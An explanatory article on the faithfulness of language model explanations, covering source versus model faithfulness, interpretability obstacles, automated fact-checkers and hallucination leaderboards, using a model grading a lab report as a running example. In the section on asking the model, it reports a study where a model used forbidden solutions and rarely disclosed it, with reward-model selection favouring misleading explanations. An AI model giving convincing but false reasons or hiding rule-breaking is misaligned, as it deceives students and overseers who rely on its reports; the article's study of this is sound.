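# Faithfulness of language model explanations and how to check it

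## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. To answer a user, the program predicts one word or piece, adds it to the text so far, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The user's text is called the prompt and the reply is called the output. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models.

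People often want explanations from language models. A student pastes in a page of a chemistry textbook and asks what it means. A teacher uploads thirty essays and asks for comments on each. A school has a model score lab reports and give a reason for every score. "Explanation" here covers accounts of a text, feedback on a piece of work, and reasons for a decision.

An explanation can be unfaithful to its source or to the model that produced it. *Source faithfulness* is the degree to which a source supports the explanation's content. The source is the text the explanation should be based on, such as a textbook chapter, a student's submission or a marking scheme. *Model faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation states what actually led the model to its answer. Researchers call both "faithfulness". Lyu (2024) points out in *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models*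 that the two require a checker to compare the explanation with different things. A reader can check a summary against the document, but checking a model's stated reason requires knowing how the model reached its answer, which usually nobody does.

Suppose a student grows cress in two trays, gives fertilizer to one and plain water to the other, and describes the second in a lab report as the control tray. A model scores the report against a rubric, the written criteria for marking, and comments, "Your report has no control group, so I gave 6 out of 10 for method." The comment is wrong about the report, but it may still give the real reason for the mark. The model may have missed the control tray and lowered the mark because of that. Or the mark may have come from something else, such as the report's length, and the comment gives a more respectable reason instead. The student can't tell which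 happened from the comment alone, because its wording is the same in both cases.

### Faithful to a source

The study of source faithfulness grew out of machine translation and automatic summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles and mark every phrase that the article did not support. These phrases counted as hallucinations even if they were true, but paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article did not.

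They then sorted hallucinations by where the content came from. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article named him as a candidate's likely rival. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material that is not in the document, as when another system gave Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel.

The wording that has since become standard differs from Maynez and colleagues'. According to the history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is content that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The two versions mostly agree, but they differ on the Khan example. Maynez and colleagues say the article merely fails to confirm that Khan had been mayor, so the error would be extrinsic under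 the later wording. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for hallucination, instead measures extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. A reported hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it is based on. Under the standard wording, "Your report has no control group" is intrinsic, because the report describes one. "You kept the trays on a windowsill" would be extrinsic if the report never mentions where they stood.

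For the four systems that Maynez and colleagues tested, between 73 and 79 percent of summaries contained a hallucination on which all three annotators agreed. Those systems are long obsolete and their rates are only of historical interest, but the comparison with people is still useful. The rate for summaries by the BBC's own journalists was 77 percent, because a journalist's opening sentence often contains true details that the rest of the article does not repeat. So a text can be full of hallucinations, in this sense, without saying anything false. The systems' hallucinations, however, were mostly false. Even for the best system, over 90 percent were erroneous.

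This is why we need to distinguish source faithfulness from *factuality*, which is agreement with the world. Liu and colleagues imagine giving a model the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asking where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues conclude that no one can label an output an error without first naming the reference that defines truth for the task and deciding which reference takes priority when two conflict.

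Teachers face this problem with old textbooks. If a 1995 chapter counts nine planets, an explanation that repeats that number is faithful to the chapter but out of date. Changing it to eight without saying so would make the explanation factual but misreport the chapter. A good tutor would give the chapter's count and mention that astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006. Maynez and colleagues were willing to let a summary draw on background knowledge as long as the result was true, though they noted that the field had reached no consensus. Their view seems right for textbook explanations, since outside knowledge often makes a passage easier to follow. Such knowledge helps much less with feedback, because a tutor can't work out what this student wrote from facts about cress.

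### Faithful to what produced the answer

The other sense comes from research on explaining the decisions of opaque models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and complain that other researchers keep conflating the two. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" in this situation. A less convincing explanation might at least make the judge hesitate to rely on the prediction.

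If faithfulness and plausibility differ, several natural ways of checking an explanation fail. One is asking readers to rate it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by reading whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with the correct answer also fails, because a faithful explanation of a wrong mark has to include the mistake that caused it. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), points out that the correct reasoning for a task exists independently of what the model did. A comment may give exactly the reason an experienced teacher would give for a 6, even though the model reached 6 another way.

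An explanation can even be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each of a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats usefulness to the reader as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

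Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of a model's "reasoning process", only working assumptions that other researchers had left unstated. One is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Suppose a model gives two nearly identical lab reports 6 for method, but attributes one mark to a missing control group and the other to too few measurements. Under this assumption, the two explanations can't both be faithful. The assumption is more useful for catching unfaithful explanations than for certifying faithful ones, because one such pair is enough to show a problem, while certification would take a huge number of cases. Six years later, Sun still describes every available test as a proxy, because no one can observe the decision process directly. In her experiments on chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before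 its final answer), training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness did not consistently improve its results on others.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies the process it describes, so it will misdescribe that process on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. For example, a school could reasonably ask whether one model's reasons for the method marks it gives on lab reports are reliable enough to act on, and the answer might be yes for lab reports but no for essays.

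### Three questions about one comment

"Your report has no control group, so I gave 6 out of 10 for method" contains three claims, and each needs its own check.

The claim that the report lacks a control group can be checked for source faithfulness by comparing it with the report. The report describes a control tray, so the claim is unfaithful.

**Does the rubric deduct marks for that?** This question is also about source faithfulness, with the rubric as the source. Suppose the rubric deducts marks for a missing control group and for not repeating measurements, but not for spelling. Then the comment is right about the rubric, even though the deduction does not apply to this student.

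**Is that why the model gave 6?** This is a question about model faithfulness, and we can't answer it from either document. We need evidence from the model's internal workings or from its behavior, such as whether the mark and the stated reason change when we change the report.

A comment can pass any one of these checks and fail another. The table shows three hypothetical gradings of the cress report, whose author also measured each tray only once and misspelled several words. It specifies what lowered the mark in each case, which we wouldn't know in real grading.

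| Comment | What lowered the mark | True of the report? | In the rubric? | The model's actual reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your report has no control group, so I gave 6." | The model missed the control tray | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Your method section has spelling mistakes, so I gave 6." | The spelling mistakes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "You measured each tray only once, so I gave 6." | The report's short length | Yes | Yes | No |

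All three comments sound like something a teacher might write, so plausibility can't distinguish them. The student can rebut the control-group comment by pointing to the tray. The spelling comment is faithful to the model, so it exposes a grading fault that the teacher can correct. The comment about measurements is more troublesome because the student can confirm it against the report and the teacher can find the deduction in the rubric, so both accept it. Next time the student repeats every measurement but writes a report of the same length, and gets another 6.

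### Supported in every sentence, and still misleading

An explanation can be faithful to its sources and still mislead. Suppose the cress report explains that the student planned a second round of measurements but mold killed the seedlings first. The model comments, "You measured each tray only once. The rubric takes marks off for that." The sources support both sentences, but a teacher who reads only the comment will wrongly conclude that the student never thought of repeating the measurements. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limit of such methods, since a logically sound claim can still mislead because readers infer more than it states.

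True statements can also mislead through the way they are arranged. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduced a test set of texts in which each claim is correct but the overall story is distorted. "You added fertilizer. The seedlings died" would fit that set if something else killed the seedlings, because it implies that the fertilizer did.

Every useful comment leaves out most of the report, so leaving something out is not in itself a fault. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding gaps in summaries of hospital records, checks separately whether a piece of the source belongs in the summary and whether it appears there. It counts only content that belongs but does not appear as an omission. A comment about missing repeats should mention the mold but not the color of the trays. Someone has to judge what is relevant, and the comment alone doesn't help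 them do so.

Omissions are also hard to catch. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information leaves no text to inspect, so a claim-by-claim check of an explanation will miss it. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in judge models, which are language models that assess another model's output. They built 500 pairs of medical notes, each pair differing by a single planted error, and recorded how often a judge model scored the flawed note lower. Random guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing one.

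Rewording the instructions did not help much. Making the judge first list the facts in the consultation transcript and then look for each one in the note did help, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission. Physicians in a separate study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness seems specific to the machine reviewers. These percentages come from medical notes and should not be applied to lab reports. Fox and colleagues propose that the judge misses omissions because an open question like "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to check, which would also apply to feedback.

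An explanation is also less faithful if it omits a cause. Suppose a model lowers a student's mark both because the report is short and because it has only one round of measurements. The explanation "You measured each tray only once, so I gave 6" then includes one real cause and omits the other, so it falls somewhere in the middle of Jacovi and Goldberg's scale. A student who acts on it will recover some of the lost marks but won't know why they lost the rest.

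## Why is it hard to tell from the model itself where an explanation came from?

Suppose the student with the cress report wants to know what really lowered the mark. The language model that did the marking has no list of reasons that anyone could look up. It turns text into numbers, does a very long calculation with them, and turns the result back into text.

### How a model produces a comment

The program first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "Control" might be one token and "seedlings" two. It then replaces each token with a list of numbers, often thousands of them. These numbers and the ones the model computes from them are the model's *activations*.

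The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the numbers for "tray" differ between "control tray" and "baking tray". Another part of the layer then transforms each token's numbers separately. Both steps depend on the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training and then leave fixed. Anything the model learned about control groups from textbooks is somewhere in those weights.

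After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the model has written "I gave" and only "6" and "7" are serious candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, "6" has a probability of 73 percent. At 0.5, it has 88 percent, because a lower temperature favors the leading token. The program usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, then runs the calculation again for the next one.

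Nobody wrote the rules that this calculation follows. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms a model learns from it (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

### Text, training and cues go through the same calculation

The sentence "Your report has no control group" could have several origins. The model may have misread the report. It may have learned in training that school lab reports often lack a control group. Or the teacher's instructions may have mentioned that this class tends to forget controls, and the model may have followed that cue. All of these influences reach the output through the same layers, and no step labels a token to show which of them mattered.

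Often the contributions of the report and the trained weights can't be separated, even in principle. The model needs its weights to process the report, so every word of the comment depends on both. Asking what share came from the report is like asking what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width. It makes more sense to ask whether changing the report would have changed the comment.

Activity in a particular attention head is not a reliable sign that an answer came from the prompt. Earlier researchers had described "context heads" that handle the supplied text and "memory heads" that handle trained knowledge. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this idea by giving a small model false statements about capital cities and switching off attention heads one at a time. Four heads strongly affected which answer the model gave when the false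 claim was a single sentence. When a persuasive paragraph backed the claim, two of the four had the opposite effect.

The wording of a claim also affects whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) told models that grass is purple and then asked what color it is. One model followed the prompt 90 percent of the time when the prompt described the grass as "definitely purple", but only 14 percent of the time when it called this an unverified rumor. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made almost no difference, so a person would have trouble guessing in advance which phrases matter.

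Text supplied with a question can affect a model's answer even when the text is irrelevant. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which six models were given other text along with the question. In over 60 percent of cases, they did not use the answer they had learned, whether or not the text was relevant.

### Why single numbers can't be read

A technician with full access to the model could print every activation for the cress report, but none of the numbers would mean "control group missing". A single neuron, the unit that produces one of these numbers, often responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names.

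The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has numbers to represent them with, so the concepts have to share numbers. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colors and two numbers. The colors can be spaced evenly around a circle, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). If the first number is −0.5, the color could be green or blue, and the second number is needed to tell which. This works as long as only one color is present. If all three are present, each number adds up to zero and the information is lost.

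A model can use the same numbers for several concepts because only a few of its concepts are relevant to any given text. A report about cress rarely involves maritime law, so concepts from the two subjects can share numbers without often interfering. Researchers have shown that small artificial networks store concepts this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Some tools can partly separate concepts that share numbers, but they require specialist work and access to the model's internals.

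### Asking the model

The student could ask, "Why did you give me 6?" The answer will be fluent, but the model produces it in the same way as the original comment, one token at a time. If the mark came before the reason, the words of the reason can't have caused the mark. If the reason came first, its words were part of the input when the model chose the mark. They may have influenced it, but the model could also have arrived at 6 without them.

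The later answer may still reflect how the model reached its original one, because the model stores activations from the text it has already processed, and these can carry traces of that process. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, found such a trace in four models. They showed each model a one-sentence document, asked a factual question such as the capital of France, and then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. A model gave the same answer whether the document was "The capital of France is Paris" or a sentence about snow, but it attributed the answer to the document in the first case and to its own knowledge in the second.

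The researchers then edited the stored activations after the models had answered but before asking them about the source. Replacing or removing the document never changed the attribution. The attribution changed every time when the researchers replaced the activations for the question and answer with those from a run that had used a different document, even though the question and answer were worded identically. The models evidently relied on information stored while answering and did not go back to compare the answer with the document.

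This is good evidence that a trace exists, but not that models report their sources accurately. Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which both the answer and the attribution were as expected, and they could not tell whether the trace reflects a document the model used or merely had available. Choosing between two possible sources for a capital city is also much easier than explaining a mark for method. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even on simple questions about where an item came from, accuracy depended on how the conversation was structured.

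Training can also favor false explanations. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict which replies people prefer, and training pushes the language model toward replies that score well. Neither the people nor the reward model has information about how the language model arrived at its answer, so a false reason scores higher than the true one if it is more convincing.

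Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, set up a case where this could happen. They gave a small model algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use the solutions. It used them anyway, and its accuracy was 18 percentage points higher than when they replaced the relevant solution with one to an unrelated problem. Its responses rarely disclosed this. The researchers then had the model write 16 responses to each problem and used a reward model to choose the best. Accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent, while the share of responses that disclosed using the solutions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent.

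Picking the best of 16 attempts would improve accuracy even without cheating, so the rise in accuracy does not show that the chosen responses relied more on the book. The experiment does show that a reward model can favor a correct answer with a misleading explanation. When Ferreira and colleagues also gave the reward model information about whether the answer changed without the solution, misleading explanations became less common. A grader trained on teachers' approval could have the same problem, because "your method lacked repeats" is a more acceptable reason for a 6 than "your report was short", whichever was the real reason.

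### Closed models and changing marks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models, so a teacher who uses one through a website cannot examine its activations. These companies often show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and the summary may itself be unfaithful to that reasoning. Researchers outside the companies mostly study models with downloadable weights. The models in the experiments on capitals, grass and source reports were all far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and may work differently in detail.

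A teacher can still change a report and have the model grade it again, but the mark may change even if the report doesn't. At a temperature of 1, the model in the earlier example would write "7" about once in four attempts. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, but small differences in how computers round numbers can still change which token that is when the top two are nearly tied.

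How much this matters depends on the task. Xue, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Consistency of Automatic Scoring with Large Language Models*, had versions of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Qwen repeatedly score written answers, including some from a science assessment. Each model's repeated scores agreed almost perfectly at every temperature they tried, but scores from different models agreed only moderately.

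Longer exams leave more room for variation. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), one model graded 435 exam scripts four times each, using 28 criteria worth 40 points in total. Only 49 percent of students got the same total all four times. In 77 percent of comparisons between two runs, a student's totals were within one point of each other. The average change across the class was almost zero, so a school that checked only class averages would have missed the variation.

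Human markers also sometimes disagree with their own earlier marks. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* measured this consistency for models and people marking medical exams, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The most consistent model scored 0.93, and the three human markers scored between 0.85 and 0.98.

Consistency is not evidence that a mark is right or that the stated reason is faithful. Xue and colleagues found no association between a model's agreement with itself and its accuracy. A model that always overlooks the control tray will consistently give the cress report a 6. Agreement between different models was associated with accuracy, but different models can make the same mistake.

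When a model grades the same report several times, its explanations may vary more than its marks. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), researchers asked a model the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times. Its answers to factual questions, such as the publication reference, were nearly the same each time, but its answers to open-ended questions varied more. A student could therefore get a 6 twice with two different explanations. Variation also complicates tests that change the report to see whether the mark changes. If adding a paragraph turns a 6 into a 7, the teacher needs to have the model grade both versions several times before attributing the difference to the paragraph.

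### What an outside check can establish

These obstacles all make it harder to check model faithfulness, but a reader can still check source faithfulness by comparing a comment with the report, without knowing anything about activations.

But what we can conclude from a successful check still depends on how the model produced the comment. Suppose a model writes "You measured each tray only once" on nearly every school lab report because the fault is so common. A teacher who checks the comment against the cress report will find that it is correct, and may conclude that the model read the report carefully. The model then writes the same comment on the next student's report, where it is wrong because that student measured everything three times.

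A model trained on many accounts of photosynthesis can accurately explain a textbook chapter on the subject while making little use of the chapter. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when a supplied document overlaps with the training data, a model can produce the same words by reading the document or from memory. They compared Wikipedia passages that nine models had probably seen in training with newer passages that the models had not seen. Measures based on the text and its word probabilities barely distinguished the two groups. Activations distinguished them better, but could not show whether a model had relied on memory for any one answer.

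The difference between using the text and working from memory shows when the text departs from what the model would expect. If a chapter uses an unusual definition, a model working from memory may replace it with the familiar one. A correct explanation of a standard chapter is therefore little evidence of how the model will handle an unusual one. A teacher can test whether a model uses the text by including chapters with unusual definitions and lab reports for which the usual criticism would be wrong.

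## How can an answer be checked against its source, and how often does it fail?

A teacher can check one comment on one lab report by reading both. Checking comments on thirty essays, or a long summary of a textbook chapter, would take hours, so researchers have automated the comparison. A program splits the answer into single claims and finds the part of the source that bears on each one. It then decides whether that part *entails* the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if that part of the source is true. The program reports the share of claims that are entailed.

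### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A model might summarize the cress report like this: "The student grew cress in two trays on a windowsill. One tray got fertilizer, and the other got plain water as a control. The student measured each tray three times." The summary contains five claims.

| Claim | Relevant passage in the report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The student grew cress in two trays | "I planted cress in two trays" | Supported |
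| The trays stood on a windowsill | None | Unsupported addition |
| One tray got fertilizer | "Tray A had fertilizer" | Supported |
| The other tray got plain water as a control | "Tray B, the control tray, had only water" | Supported |
| The student measured each tray three times | "I measured each tray once" | Contradiction |

FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns verdicts like these into a number. If *A* is the set of claims in an answer *y*, and *C* is the source, the answer's score is

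$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

The term after the sum is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The cress summary scores (1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.6. A model's FActScore is the average of these scores over the prompts it answers, so refusing a prompt doesn't lower it.

The formula gives every error the same weight. The errors about the windowsill and the three measurements each lower the summary's score by 0.2, although only the one about the measurements could affect a student's mark. The score also depends on how the program splits the text. If it divides the fourth claim into "the other tray got plain water" and "that tray was the control", the same summary has six claims and scores 0.67. Two FActScores are therefore comparable only if the same program split both texts.

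Splitting can also separate a claim from its context. Nobody can check "The other tray got plain water" without knowing which tray it refers to, so some programs rewrite each claim to make sense by itself before checking it. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, tested splitting and rewriting with ten checkers, and neither step changed any checker's average score by more than half a point. But their test items were already individual claims, so there was little to split.

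In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that four of the five smallest checkers they tested did better when they received a summary one claim at a time than when they received it whole. Two large language models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, did better with the whole summary, though their instructions also differed between the two conditions.

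A checker can read all of a lab report, so finding the relevant passage is easy. A textbook may be too long for that, so the checker has to search it. If the search misses the right page, a claim that the book supports will look unsupported. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, the "RAG" in Tamber and colleagues' title, a program does a similar search before the model answers and gives it the passages to answer from. A checker can then use the same passages, but it will not detect that the search picked the wrong chapter.

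### Deciding whether the source supports a claim

The hardest step is the entailment decision, and there are several ways to make it.

A *trained entailment model* is a fairly small model that scores how well a passage supports a claim. Its developers train it on many passage-claim pairs with known answers. SummaC, an early system, scored each sentence of a summary against sentences of the document and combined the results. This method works badly when the evidence is spread out, as when a student introduces the trays on page one and mentions the water on page two. Later systems, such as MiniCheck, compare claims with longer stretches of text. Labels from people are expensive, so MiniCheck's developers had GPT-4 write training examples that contained errors.

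A checker can also use *question answering*. It turns the claim into a question, such as "How many times did the student measure each tray?", and answers it first from the summary and then from the report. The answers, "three" and "once", don't match, so it flags the claim. It also flags a claim when the report provides no answer, as with "Where did the trays stand?" The method misses an error if the question doesn't ask about the detail that is wrong. For example, "What did the student measure?" gets the same answer from both texts.

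The third option is a general-purpose judge model. It needs instructions but no special training, and it can combine evidence from several places. But it costs more to run, and its verdicts can be wrong in the same ways as any other language model output.

### How often checkers agree with people

Researchers test these checkers by comparing their results with human labels. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) made the test in *FaithBench* deliberately difficult. They had short passages summarized by ten language models and kept the passages with summaries on which five popular checkers disagreed most. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, then marked suspect phrases in 660 summaries of 66 passages.

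The annotators had three labels for a suspect phrase. *Unwanted* meant that the phrase contradicted the passage or added something that was neither supported nor true. *Benign* meant that it added something the passage did not support but that was true or sensible enough for a reader to accept. *Questionable* meant that people might disagree about the phrase. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, agreement between annotators was 0.75 for summaries that were either clearly fine or clearly bad. It fell to 0.58 when the questionable cases were a separate category. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, it was sometimes as low as 0. No checker can agree with people better than they agree with each other, so its agreement with them on borderline cases will be limited.

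Bao and colleagues scored the checkers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a checker flags and the share of sound summaries it passes. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo used as a judge, scored 58 percent, and the trained models scored between 49 and 56 percent. These scores understate how well the checkers usually do. The passages were chosen because checkers disagreed about their summaries, and at least one checker is wrong in any disagreement, so the same checkers were likely to score badly on them.

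Tamber and colleagues later tested more checkers on FaithBench and three other collections of labeled summaries. They left out FaithBench's benign and questionable cases, which made the task clearer. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for some of the better checkers.

| Checker | What it reads | FaithBench | Average of four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (trained) | One claim at a time | 66.7 | 67.1 |
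| Bespoke-MiniCheck (trained) | Whole summary | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | Whole summary | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini (judge) | Whole summary | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| o3-mini with FaithJudge | Whole summary and labeled examples | 84.0 | Not tested |

Neither group included a question-answering checker, so these results don't show how that method compares. The judges in the table are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

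FaithJudge, in the last row, is Tamber and colleagues' own method. Before the judge assesses a summary, it receives nine other summaries of the same passage, with the phrases that annotators marked, their labels and the related parts of the source. The judge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that annotators labeled unwanted (81.3 percent) and passed 176 of the 203 sound ones (86.7 percent), for an average of 84.0 percent. The method probably works because different models often make mistakes about the same details in a passage. The judge caught more hallucinations when it received more labeled examples.

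Borderline cases remained difficult for FaithJudge, which flagged only 34 of 84 benign summaries. When Tamber and colleagues counted benign and questionable summaries as hallucinated, its balanced accuracy was 77.6 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for the same judge without examples. They also noticed mistakes in FaithBench's human labels, so some of the judge's apparent errors may have been correct judgments.

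A school could use this method for a textbook. A teacher would mark the errors in a few summaries of a chapter, and the judge could use those marked summaries to check every later summary of the same chapter. The method is much less practical for feedback on students' reports, because each report is a new source. Labeling nine sets of comments on one report would take longer than writing the comments.

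### A checker that explains its verdicts

Most trained checkers output only a score, so the teacher still has to find the error. FaithLens, which Si and colleagues built, also writes a short explanation. For the cress summary, it might write that the summary describes three rounds of measurements but the report only one.

To train FaithLens, Si and colleagues had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write an explanation and a verdict for many pairs of documents and claims. They discarded examples with a wrong verdict, examples whose explanation did not make a smaller model more confident in the right verdict, and examples that did not help with a varied enough set of other cases. They trained FaithLens on the rest, then improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training favors those that earn a higher reward. An output earned one point for a correct verdict,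 one for the right format, and one if its explanation led an untrained small model to the correct verdict.

On twelve collections of labeled claims, FaithLens had an average macro-F1 of 86.4, slightly above GPT-5.2's 86.1. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to faithful and hallucinated claims. The twelve collections did not include FaithBench, so we can't compare these scores with FaithJudge's results. Checking 1,200 claims cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. People compared 120 of FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's and found FaithLens's more helpful in 43 percent of cases and less helpful in 13 percent.

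FaithLens's explanations help a teacher find the error, but its training didn't reward model faithfulness, so they can't be relied on to show how it reached its verdict. A teacher can still use them safely by looking up the passage.

### FACTS Grounding

Most published failure rates come from leaderboards that use automated checkers. One is FACTS Grounding, a test from Google. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version. Each item has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a user's request and an instruction to answer only from the document. The requests involve summarizing, rewriting or answering questions about texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The people who wrote the requests avoided tasks that need mathematics or expert knowledge.

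Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, read each answer. A judge passes an answer only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. The cress summary, with its FActScore of 0.6, would fail. A model's score is the average of its pass rates from the two judges. Using two judges reduces the effect of either one's preference for its own writing.

A model could do well under this rule by making almost no specific claims. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a research report. The reply says that wind energy is renewable and clean but "has some challenges too", which the report supports but which tells the user very little. The judges therefore also decide whether each answer properly addresses the request, and they count evasive answers as failures.

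Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in Cheng and colleagues' results, with 74.2 percent, followed by GPT-5 (69.6), Gemini 3 Pro (69.0), Claude 4.5 Opus (62.1), GPT-4.1 (45.6) and o3 (36.2). In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.2 led with 76.17 percent. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

The judges also make many errors, so GPT-5.2 did not necessarily misreport the document in 24 percent of its answers. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers, 252 rated fully supported and 68 not. The precision and recall they report imply the following counts.

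| Judge | Caught, of 68 unsupported answers | Wrongly rejected, of 252 supported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

A judge that approved every answer would have been right 79 percent of the time, more often than either of these, but it would have been useless for finding errors. If the judges made mistakes at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model whose answers were all faithful would score only about 78 percent, and a model with no faithful answers would score about 42 percent. Because o3 scored below 42 percent, the rates can't have carried over exactly, unless the judges disqualified many of its answers as evasive. Still, a score in the seventies may be close to the highest this test allows, and large differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves.

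### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard that covers only summaries. In November 2025, it replaced its original set of 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover fields such as law, medicine and education. About half are difficult texts, such as the technical manual for an electronic device.

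Vectara prompts the model to use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary within 20 percent of the passage's length. HHEM, Vectara's own trained checker, then scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that do. Refusals don't count toward the rate, so Vectara also publishes how often each model refuses.

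At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model on most other tests, had a rate of 13.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10 percent. Rates were higher for difficult articles and generally higher for longer ones.

Rates like these depend heavily on which texts a test includes. On Vectara's original articles, HHEM flagged 1.5 percent of GPT-4o's summaries. FaithBench took passages from the same collection but chose those where the checkers disagreed. Annotators found an unwanted hallucination in 39 percent of GPT-4o's summaries of those passages. A school that wants to know how often a model will misreport the school's textbooks has to test the model on them.

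The failure rate also depends on the task. When Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge to compare models, it flagged hallucinations in 17 of the 139 answers that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave to questions about a passage. It flagged 77 of the model's 150 descriptions of businesses based on structured data. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it flagged 1 answer and 6 descriptions. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Tamber and colleagues had removed sources on which no earlier model had hallucinated.

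### Do models that reason at length summarize less faithfully?

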